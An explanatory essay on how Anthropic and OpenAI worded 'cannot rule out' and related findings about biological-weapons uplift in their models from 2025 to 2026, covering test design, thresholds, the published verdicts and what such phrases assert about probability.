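# "Cannot rule out" findings in AI biology risk assessments and what they assert

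## How developers test for biological uplift and reach a verdict

A "cannot rule out" finding is a developer's published conclusion that its tests did not exclude a dangerous capability in an AI model. Anthropic published one in May 2025 about its new model, Claude Opus 4, in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and explains the decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) states that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections, chiefly against the risk that a model would give real help to someone with modest scientific training who wanted to build a biological weapon. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these protections in place.

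The sentence leaves open whether Opus 4 could give such help. Anthropic did not call it probable or put a number on the possibility, yet it applied the same protections it would have applied had it been sure. Shortly after the release, the research group Epoch AI asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the decision at all. The answer depends on what the company tested, what standard it used, and how it got from the scores to a decision.

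### Uplift and the novice

Developers look for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. Biological knowledge in a model is not alarming by itself, since libraries and websites already hold a great deal of it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet as the comparison because it is the most accessible alternative.

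The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources. Another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the uplift was the Claude group's average score divided by the internet-only group's, about 2.5. The trial measured only the quality of written plans, not laboratory work.

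The comparison also needs a fixed date for the tools it uses as a baseline. Anthropic measured success against the tools of 2023, and OpenAI uses those of 2021. Without a fixed date, a dangerous model would show no uplift once an equally dangerous rival was on the market, because the rival would count among the available tools.

For Anthropic, the "novice" in these comparisons is someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, rather than a random member of the public. The comparisons focus on novices because they vastly outnumber trained virologists, so a model that brought them up to the necessary level would greatly enlarge the pool of people able to do catastrophic harm.

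### The thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance by a developer, that calls for stronger safeguards. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only chemical and biological weapons, with separate thresholds for known and novel ones. The thresholds' short names, CB-1 and CB-2, come from Anthropic's system cards, such as the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The nearest equivalent elsewhere is the "High" level of biological and chemical capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach.

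| Threshold | The capability | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining a CBRN weapon and using it | The ASL-3 standards for deployment and for security |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | The same kind of help to the same people, for known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Protections at least equal to ASL-3 |
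| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | Replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop and deploy a novel weapon | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Meaningful help to novices, beyond what the tools of 2021 offer, that enables them to create known threats | Safeguards against misuse before external release, and matching security controls |

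ASL-3 adds deployment and security protections to the ASL-2 baseline, which consists mainly of training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic attackers. The weights are the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without any protections. The main deployment addition is a set of classifiers, separate systems that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. For security, Anthropic listed more than 100 controls in its announcement of the measures, most of them against theft of the weights. Anthropic has committed to keeping ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, as the research organisation GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

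None of the four definitions contains a success rate. They rely instead on the words "significant" and "meaningful". A critique on an online forum, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that OpenAI's High level might refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them, and Anthropic's wording has the same gap. CB-2 is somewhat more concrete, since Anthropic added that the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds and that the harm is at least on the scale of COVID-19. Still, nobody can test a model against such a definition directly, so testers have to choose their own tasks and pass marks as proxies. Some of the doubt in a "cannot rule out" finding may therefore come from the definition rather than the model.

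### From threat model to safeguards

Testing begins with a threat model, which describes who might attempt an attack, by what route, and where they would get stuck. Anthropic focused on biological weapons with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and on long processes that require knowledge and skill and often fail. It then chose tests relevant to the difficult steps. For the ASL-3 threshold, these included the uplift trial, interviews of the model by biodefence specialists, question sets on virology and on weapons, and longer tasks that the model had to complete by itself with software tools.

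Testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, which is called elicitation. Anthropic supplies tools and revises its prompts after each failure. It uses a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, because a real attacker might talk the model out of its refusals or steal the weights. For Opus 4, it also tested several snapshots from different points in training and compiled the scores achieved by any of them. OpenAI follows a similar procedure and treats even the results of thorough testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

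People decide the verdict rather than reading it directly from test scores. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team, which runs the tests, wrote a report on Opus 4, a second internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the determination. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, and Anthropic's practice looks much the same.

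The last step is to choose safeguards based on the verdict. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic anticipated the Opus 4 situation, acknowledging that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out the risk to its own satisfaction even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

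### What a verdict is about

Four things are easy to confuse in these assessments: what a model can do with its safeguards removed, what it will do as deployed, how much a novice gains from it, and how likely an attack is.

The difference between a model's ability and its deployed behaviour is clearest when two products share one model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which is open to the public, blocks high-risk biology tasks, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Mythos may therefore answer a question that Fable blocks, even though their underlying ability is the same. Safeguards also changed the results when Opus 4 was tested on plainly harmful requests. The model answered a small number of them, including some about biology. When Anthropic reran the biology-related prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked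 every harmful response without changing the model's knowledge of biology.

A model's ability in biology also doesn't establish how much it would help a novice. Anthropic uses a set of virology questions with images, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, on which experts average 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, had already scored above that average, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a novice must still know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and complete the work. The biodefence specialists who questioned Opus 4 found that it still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

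An attack requires someone who wants to commit one, has the materials and persists. Anthropic put the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that its staff disagree about the size of the risk. OpenAI separates capability from risk in a table, which lists the High capability alongside the associated risk of more likely and more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents.

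A threshold verdict concerns how much a novice would gain from the model without its safeguards. It does not describe what the public gets from the product or estimate the chance of an attack. Developers consider that chance earlier, when they decide where to set the threshold. The two judgments are not perfectly separate in practice. Deloitte's specialists, for instance, had to judge whether releasing Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use, which depends on conditions in the world as well as on the model.

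Developers assess a model's residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, separately from its capabilities. OpenAI does this in a safeguards report, and Anthropic, under its 2026 policy, does it in periodic risk reports. One document can contain both kinds of conclusion. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, and also that its mitigations make the catastrophic risk in that category "low, but still not negligible". The statements are compatible because only the second takes the safeguards into account.

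### Two kinds of test, three verdicts

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests and rule-in tests. A rule-out test is one that nearly every dangerous model would pass. If a model fails, the developer has good reason to think it is safe, but a pass shows little because many harmless models would also pass. A rule-in test is one that few harmless models would pass, so a pass is good evidence of danger. Rule-in tests are harder to pass and much harder to run, and they usually involve trials with human participants.

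Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and each pass removes a reason to be confident that the model is safe without proving that it is dangerous. By the time of Opus 4, Anthropic considered the SecureBio virology questions saturated because every recent Claude model exceeded the expert average, and the result could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

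In another test, a pair of long virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Scores in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic's overall verdicts were milder than these scores alone would suggest. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 and left open whether Opus 4 did. Other evidence supported the milder verdicts. On 33 questions about biological weapons, for example, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, short of the pass mark of 27, though Anthropic thought the grading unreliable.

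For each threshold, a developer can conclude that its tests ruled out the capability, showed it, or did neither. In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic ruled out the higher ASL-4 threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, but left ASL-3 open. OpenAI's procedure has a comparable third option, which is for its advisory group to ask for deeper research before making a recommendation. The "cannot rule out" wording also appears outside biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out its highest level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model and was tightening its security controls.

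The choice of safeguards, by contrast, is usually yes or no. Anthropic could release Opus 4 under ASL-2 or ASL-3. Its announcement restated the rule that a model needs the higher standard if it reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below. "Shown" and "neither" therefore lead to the same protections. Even "excluded" sometimes comes with extra ones. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 but still restricted access to some of its biological research abilities, so readers cannot infer the verdict from the safeguards. An open verdict may also stay open, because Anthropic now says that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant mitigations are already in place.

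That leaves three ways to read the sentence about Opus 4. It may mean that the chance of the model having the capability is too large to dismiss. It may reflect a choice to put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which then could not show that the model fell short of the threshold. Or it may be a trigger for safeguards, meaning that the evidence was strong enough to justify precautions.

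## What the published findings say, 2025 to 2026

The biology tests of Opus 4 ended without a clear answer. OpenAI reached a similar position two months later, and Anthropic did so again with more capable models in 2026. The two companies have described this position in several ways, which do not all assert the same thing.

### Four forms of statement

The published conclusions take four forms:

- Failure to exclude: the developer could not show that the model lacks the capability. "We cannot rule out" is the usual phrase.
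- No definitive evidence: the developer has not shown that the model has the capability.
- "Treat as": the developer announces how it will handle the model without saying whether the model has the capability.
- Flat verdict: the developer states that the model meets the threshold, or that it does not.

A failure to exclude means a developer has not shown that its model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, while a lack of definitive evidence means it has not shown that the model could. Nobody has definitive evidence that a pocket calculator could help either, though anybody could rule it out, so a developer that reports only a lack of definitive evidence has not distinguished its model from a harmless one. Reporting a failure to exclude is a little more informative, because competent testers could clear a sufficiently weak model.

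"Treat as" is harder to interpret because it describes a decision. A company might treat a model as dangerous because it is nearly certain of the danger, or because it thinks the danger is remote but the safeguards are little burden. Developers often combine two or three of these forms of wording in one paragraph, and the combination matters more than any one phrase.

### A plain no for o3 and an open verdict on Opus 4

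In April 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still concluded without qualification that o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering, "do not reach the High threshold" in biology or the other two areas the company tracks. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first OpenAI issued under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which also governed its later verdicts that year.

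Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4 followed in May, and the system card words it in more than one way. In one passage, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined that Opus 4 passes the threshold, but that "we cannot rule out that further testing will show it has done so". In a later passage, it wrote that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". Taken literally, the first claim is about what Anthropic's own future tests might find, while the second is about risks, although the threshold is a level of capability. Anthropic opened the later passage with "To be clear", so it probably meant both to express the same view, and the difference should not be given much weight.

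Both passages also deny that Anthropic had found the threshold passed, so a reader can tell that Anthropic had neither confirmed this nor ruled it out. OpenAI's later wording does not pair the two denials.

Anthropic's "cannot rule out" finding on Opus 4 means more because the company published exclusions alongside it. It wrote of the same model that "we have ruled out that it needs the ASL-4 Standard", and it determined that Sonnet 4 "has not improved enough" to need ASL-3. Anthropic would not have written either statement if it used "cannot rule out" as a blanket disclaimer. It also explained why it treated the two models differently. Sonnet 4's gains were more modest, while Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts and used tools more effectively. Several outside testers told the company that Opus 4 was qualitatively different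 from any model they had tested before.

In its public announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4's capabilities required ASL-3, and that its policy allowed it to deploy a model under "a higher standard than we are sure is needed". It also said it wanted to develop and refine the protections "before we needed them". That phrase suggests that Anthropic thought Opus 4 might well turn out not to need them. The emphasis differs slightly from that of the system card, which focuses on how much the model had improved. Anthropic had already warned, when it released Sonnet 3.7, that near-future models might need ASL-3, though it concluded that Sonnet 3.7 did not.

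Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 "precautionary" and "provisional", and said it "may remove or adjust" them if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. At least on paper, the finding was temporary, with further testing to follow.

### OpenAI's precautionary formula

OpenAI made its first finding of this kind on biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out research over many steps. OpenAI decided "to treat this launch as High capability" as a precaution, although it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

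This statement combines "treat as" with a lack of definitive evidence. OpenAI did not write that it was unable to rule the capability out. A reader has to infer that from its decision to activate the safeguards, since a company confident that its model fell short of the threshold would have had little reason to do so. The summary also leaves out the threshold's comparison with the tools of 2021.

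The test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but fell short of the median expert's 42%. It correctly answered four of ten very hard SecureBio questions that depend on a thorough search of the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio found it roughly level with o3 on tasks that gain little from searching many sources.

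Some of this testing was also unreliable. When SecureBio tested the agent on two of its question sets, the agent apparently began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long chain of searches, and it scored lower than o3. In other tests, web access could inflate scores, because a model could find an answer online without doing the reasoning that the question was meant to measure.

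OpenAI also invited seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and they saw substantial potential for it to help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The most worrying of these opinions therefore concerned people with more experience than the novices covered by the High threshold.

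OpenAI justified its decision by arguing that, although the agent was only an incremental improvement on previous models, those models were "already on the cusp of High capability classification", and a series of minor gains "can move the model across the High capability threshold". This argument is sensible, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before may never find a single step large enough to change the verdict.

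In April, OpenAI said outright that o3 did not reach the threshold, and by July it was describing its previous models as very close to it. The two statements are consistent, because the headline verdict on o3 did not distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far below it. The measured change in capability between April and July was modest, but the published conclusion went from a plain denial to a full set of precautions. Readers who compared only the two conclusions would have overestimated the difference between the models.

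OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) repeats almost word for word what OpenAI had said about ChatGPT agent, that it lacked "definitive evidence" and chose "a precautionary approach". The statement applies to gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model within the GPT-5 system, and not to the fast model that answers most questions. Readers can't tell from the repeated wording whether GPT-5 was closer to the threshold than ChatGPT agent had been, or further past it.

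Neither company defined "definitive", a word Anthropic also used when it wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had "definitively passed" the threshold. This is a serious gap because nobody can test the thresholds directly. If definitive evidence means seeing a novice succeed, a developer could truthfully report having none for almost any model, however capable. If it means strong results on realistic substitutes, the developer could say in advance which results would count.

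### Anthropic's wording in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic returned to the Opus 4 decision in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first of its periodic reports on the risk from all its models. It wrote that performance had improved until the company was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards". This wording still doesn't rule out the need, but it is softer than "cannot rule out". "Cannot" suggests that the evidence would not support ruling it out, while "no longer comfortable" describes how the assessors felt about doing so.

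The February report also gave a figure that makes the original decision look more cautious. Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold for its weapons-planning trial at an uplift of 2.8 times. Opus 4 reached 2.53 times, and every participant made critical errors. Given its other evidence, Anthropic still did not treat a result below the threshold as enough to clear the model.

Anthropic now required ASL-3 for any later model whose general capabilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4 in automated tests. By February, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all had ASL-3 protections. For Opus 4.6, the most capable of them, Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial or the three days of expert questioning, and reported the Opus 4 results instead. It reserved the expensive trials for weaker models that might still qualify for ASL-2.

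This makes sense if the only decision is which safeguards to apply, since a model stronger than Opus 4 would get ASL-3 anyway. But it means that an inconclusive finding about one model became the reference point for its successors, and that Anthropic did not use its most informative tests on the models most likely to have the capability. Meanwhile, the automated results had become more worrying. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one of the long virology tasks, above the ASL-3 threshold of 0.8, and beat the human baseline on each of four general laboratory-biology tests.

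Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed" by that model and its successors. It gave three reasons: it did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that turns theory into working experiments), and its tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. More tests of the same kind would not remove any of these difficulties, so it was unclear when, if ever, the 2025 decision would stop being "provisional".

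By June 2026 Anthropic was using its new threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and new wording to apply it. It wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities", but judged that the model did not cross CB-2. In July it used the same "treat as" wording for Claude Opus 5. Unlike the two denials about Opus 4, this wording doesn't indicate what the tests found, so readers have to consult the body of the assessment. A news summary, *Behold Mythos!*, quoted Anthropic as finding it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons.

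Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. According to a summary carried by the brokerage Webull, the company was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons, which is another "treat as" finding.

The wording changed in September, with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now directly affirmed the capability, writing that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" and explaining that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. It added that "we hold this judgment with some uncertainty". Anthropic's preceding sentence contains two judgments, that the model has CB-1 capabilities and that it falls short of CB-2, so it is unclear how much of the uncertainty applies to each.

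Elsewhere in the same card Anthropic was more hesitant. Its "difficult to say" about CB-1 is close to the language about Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic used a firmer verb in the summary, changing "treat" to "judge", but still expressed doubt in the fuller discussion. The change may reflect new evidence, or only a different way of summarising the same doubt. It made little practical difference either way, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the public version, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

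### The record side by side

The table lists the main statements by date. The columns for what each company denied and affirmed cover only the quoted statement and the sentences around it.

| Document | Exact phrase | Form | What is denied | What is affirmed | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "do not reach the High threshold" | Flat verdict (no) | High capability | Nothing further | No High safeguards triggered |
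| Anthropic, Opus 4 system card, May 2025 | "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Failure to exclude | That Anthropic could exclude the risks, or had found the threshold passed | That the model does not need ASL-4 | Release under ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, same card, on Sonnet 4 | "has not improved enough" | Flat verdict (no) | A need for ASL-3 | Some improvement | Release under ASL-2 |
| Anthropic, announcement, May 2025 | "not yet determined" | No definitive evidence | That Anthropic knew whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 | That its policy permits extra caution | ASL-3, with an option to remove it |
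| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "treat this launch as High capability" | "Treat as", with no definitive evidence | Definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices | That small gains can add up to High | High safeguards activated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | "treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability" | "Treat as", with no definitive evidence | The same | A precautionary approach | High safeguards activated |
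| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | "no longer comfortable ruling out" | Failure to exclude | Confidence in an exclusion | Significant uncertainty about the actual risk | ASL-3 for Opus 4 and models at least as capable |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | "we treat the model as having" | "Treat as" | That the model crosses CB-2 | Nothing about whether it meets CB-1 | Most biology queries blocked on Fable 5 |
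| Anthropic, Opus 5, July 2026 | "we treat the model as having" | "Treat as" | CB-2 capabilities | Nothing about whether it meets CB-1 | Safeguards required at CB-1 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" | Flat verdict (yes), with a hedge | That the model meets CB-2 | CB-1 capabilities, "with some uncertainty" | Mythos for vetted users only; safeguards kept on Fable 5.1 |

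Mythos 5.1 is the only model in the table that either company judged to have the novice-level capability. The companies applied safeguards to Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as a precaution, without saying that these models had the capability. It would therefore be inaccurate to report that a developer "found" one of these five models able to help a novice build a weapon.

The safeguards in the last column varied in strictness, so "treat as" does not refer to a fixed set of measures, even within one company. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the model had "almost all biology queries blocked" at release, far more than the narrow class of weapons-related material that the May 2025 classifiers were meant to stop.

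The safeguards also had exceptions, some of them deliberate. In February Anthropic disclosed that one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the classifiers, that a few hundred other users had exemptions, and that its product for American officials with security clearances did not require the classifiers.

Another exception was a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing the August report, says that the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the safeguards, until April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access during that time. Anthropic searched the conversations with a Claude model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate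 safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. For eleven months, the precaution announced with Opus 4 was less complete than the announcement implied.

### The missing probability

No finding in the table includes a probability that the model crosses the threshold. The companies published test scores, error margins and uplift ratios, but they did not convert them into a chance that a novice would get significant or meaningful help. Instead, they used phrases such as "on the cusp", "significant uncertainty" and "some uncertainty". Most of the open verdicts are consistent with a probability of either 20% or 80%.

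Anthropic has published probabilities about biological weapons, but for a different question, the chance of a catastrophe involving novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the estimates, which come from Anthropic's August report. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon would be used at 5% to 20% per decade. These multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range that Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

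Mowshowitz thought several of the inputs were too low, and they are plainly rough. They concern expert-backed groups and an eventual attack, not how much a particular model would help a novice, so they cannot fill the gap in the findings on CB-1 or High capability. Anthropic was willing to put numbers on a long and speculative chain of events, but it published no comparable range for the narrower question of whether Opus 4 or any later model had crossed the novice threshold.

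## The reading as a claim about probability

A statement can be about probability without containing a number, as "it will probably rain" is. "We cannot rule out that this model would help a novice" may be another such statement. On this reading, a developer that publishes such a finding is giving a rough estimate of how likely the model is to have the capability.

### The case for the reading

Anyone who weighs the evidence on a question ends up with some degree of belief in each answer. The people who assessed Opus 4 had seen test scores, expert interviews and a trial, so they almost certainly had a view on how likely the model was to significantly help a novice. The natural reading of their published conclusion is that it expresses that view.

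AI companies also seem to consider the capability more likely than they did before. In September 2025 Anthropic said that improving test scores meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" the capability, which implies that it once could. A company that can rule out a capability in one model but not in the next presumably thinks the newer model is more likely to have it.

Everyday conversation also supports this reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* describes an argument by the philosophers Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew that almost anything is possible in the strict sense that a person's evidence does not logically exclude it. Mentioning a possibility would therefore be pointless unless the speaker had some reason to take it seriously. A developer that publishes a "cannot rule out" finding suggests that it has such a reason.

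American intelligence agencies have given the phrase an official meaning. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, whose glossary Foreknowledge (2012) reproduces, used "we cannot rule out" for "an unlikely, improbable, or remote event" with consequences serious enough to mention. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted such estimates, thought analysts should give readers a likelihood even when the answer was unknowable. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, he wrote that their duty was to decide how likely an attack was and then find language that would convey "our exact judgment". *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) draws on nearly 400 declassified estimates to argue that analysts should assess uncertainty rather than try to eliminate it. By that standard, a developer that reports only that it cannot exclude a capability has left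 out the information readers most need, which is how likely the capability is.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attached a glossary like the intelligence agencies' to its findings, so "cannot rule out" has to be read in its ordinary sense. In the agencies' glossary, the phrase means that something is improbable but too serious to leave out. That meaning would suit the 2025 finding on Opus 4 quite well, because Anthropic spoke of a provisional precaution, but the phrase carries it only where it has been defined for readers. The same glossary reserves "may" and "might" for cases in which analysts cannot assess the likelihood at all, which readers would not guess from ordinary English.

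### What ruling something out requires

Philosophers call a proposition epistemically possible when the relevant information does not rule it out, so this kind of possibility depends on what people know. Opus 4 either could or could not give a novice significant help. It was possible in this sense that it could, because its assessors did not know enough to rule it out.

The philosopher Ian Hacking showed in 1967 that the relevant information can include things nobody has yet noticed. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship makes mistakes while working from an old log and announces that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful look at the log would show that the wrecked ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concluded that the mate's statement was false. Keith DeRose later developed the idea into an account with two conditions, and the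 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a principle of the same form. On this account, "It might be that p" is true only if the information held by the relevant community does not rule out p and the community has no relevant way of getting information that would.

It is hard to decide which investigations are relevant. A student in an exam can truthfully say that an answer might be right, even though a textbook would settle the matter, because students aren't allowed to consult one during the exam. Similarly, a developer close to a release date may be unable to rule out a capability with the tests it can run in the next few weeks, though a year-long laboratory study could do so. If the developer skips an informative test that it had time to run, it looks more like the mate with the log.

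Neither condition mentions probability. On the simplest account, anything that nobody knows to be false is possible, whether its probability is 0.1% or 99%. Some philosophers treat a proposition as possible only if its probability reaches some threshold. This version suits the probability reading best because it sets a minimum probability, but it sets no maximum, and a reader would have to know the threshold, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published. Michael Huemer instead proposes that people rule something out when they have enough justification to dismiss it and treat the question as settled, but he thinks the amount required varies with the context.

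The philosopher David Lewis's *Elusive knowledge* (1996) offered a fuller account of ruling out. In his view, a person knows something when their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that the people discussing the matter are properly ignoring. Evidence eliminates a possibility only if the person's experience and memories would have been different had that possibility been real. Suppose assessors want to know that a model would not significantly help a novice. If the model would have scored just as high whether or not it could significantly help one, its scores do not eliminate the possibility that it could.

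Lewis used a lottery to show that whether someone can rule out an outcome has little to do with its probability. The holder of one ticket in a fair lottery does not know that it will lose, however many tickets there are. With a million tickets, the holder cannot rule out winning, even though the chance is one in a million. So "cannot rule out" sets almost no lower limit on the probability. It sets no upper limit either, because someone who held all but one of the tickets could not rule out winning. That person would normally say something stronger, but only out of a habit of helpful conversation, which a company choosing its words carefully may not follow.

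One of Lewis's rules does connect ruling out with degrees of belief. People may not ignore a possibility that they believe, or should believe, to a sufficiently high degree, and the worse a mistake would be, the lower that degree is. Lewis's jurors may ignore the theory that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. When a mistake could lead to a pandemic, people may not ignore a possibility even if its probability is small.

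Lewis explicitly denied that this rule works in reverse, so a developer may refuse to ignore a capability without thinking it fairly likely. People may be unable to ignore a possibility for other reasons, including simply that they are discussing it. Developers describe novice uplift in their threat models before they run any tests, so they are already attending to the possibility, and only evidence can rule it out.

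Lewis also thought that knowledge was sometimes the wrong thing to ask about. He wrote that jurors should care more about how strongly to believe and how to vote than about whether they can truly be said to know. A reader of a system card is in much the same position, but "cannot rule out" describes only the assessors' lack of knowledge.

### How far a test can move the probability

A test result can change the probability that a model has a capability by a lot or very little, depending on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that pass the test, and specificity is the share of models without it that fail. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these rates with the prior, which is the probability before the test.

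Suppose the prior is 10%, so that 100 of every 1,000 models like the one under test have the capability. The test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Of the 100 models with the capability, 95 pass and 5 fail. Of the 900 without it, 450 pass and 450 fail.

Of the 455 models that fail, only 5 have the capability, so failing lowers a model's probability of having it from 10% to 5/455, or about 1%. Of the 545 that pass, 95 have it, so passing raises the probability to 95/545, or about 17%. This is a rule-out test because failing it is strong evidence that a model is safe, while a model that passes is still much more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

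A pass on a harder test would be much stronger evidence. If 60% of capable models and 2% of harmless ones passed, 60 capable models and 18 harmless ones would pass, so the probability after a pass would be 60/78, or about 77%. A failure would be less reassuring, because 40 capable models would also fail. The probability after a failure would drop only to about 4%.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability after failing | Probability after passing |
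|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test | 95% | 50% | 1.1% | 17.4% |
| Harder, rule-in test | 60% | 2% | 4.3% | 76.9% |
| Saturated test | 99% | 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |

*All three rows start from a prior of 10%. The pass rates are illustrative.*

In the last row, nearly every model passes. A failure would still be reassuring, but fewer than one model in twenty would fail, and a pass barely changes the probability. A test can reach this state even if its questions stay the same, because as models learn more biology, more of the harmless ones pass and the test's specificity falls.

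This has happened to many of the tests that developers rely on. When Epoch AI reviewed them in June 2025, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered two of the three most common public sets largely saturated. The exception was SecureBio's virology questions, on which models still scored far below perfect. Anthropic counted even that set as saturated, and its sense of the word is the relevant one here because the arithmetic depends on how many models clear the pass mark, not on how much room is left above it.

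Later scores support this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions, more than twice the expert average, while Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5, 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful for CB-1. All three models are well past the mark, and their order depends on the version of the software that runs the questions.

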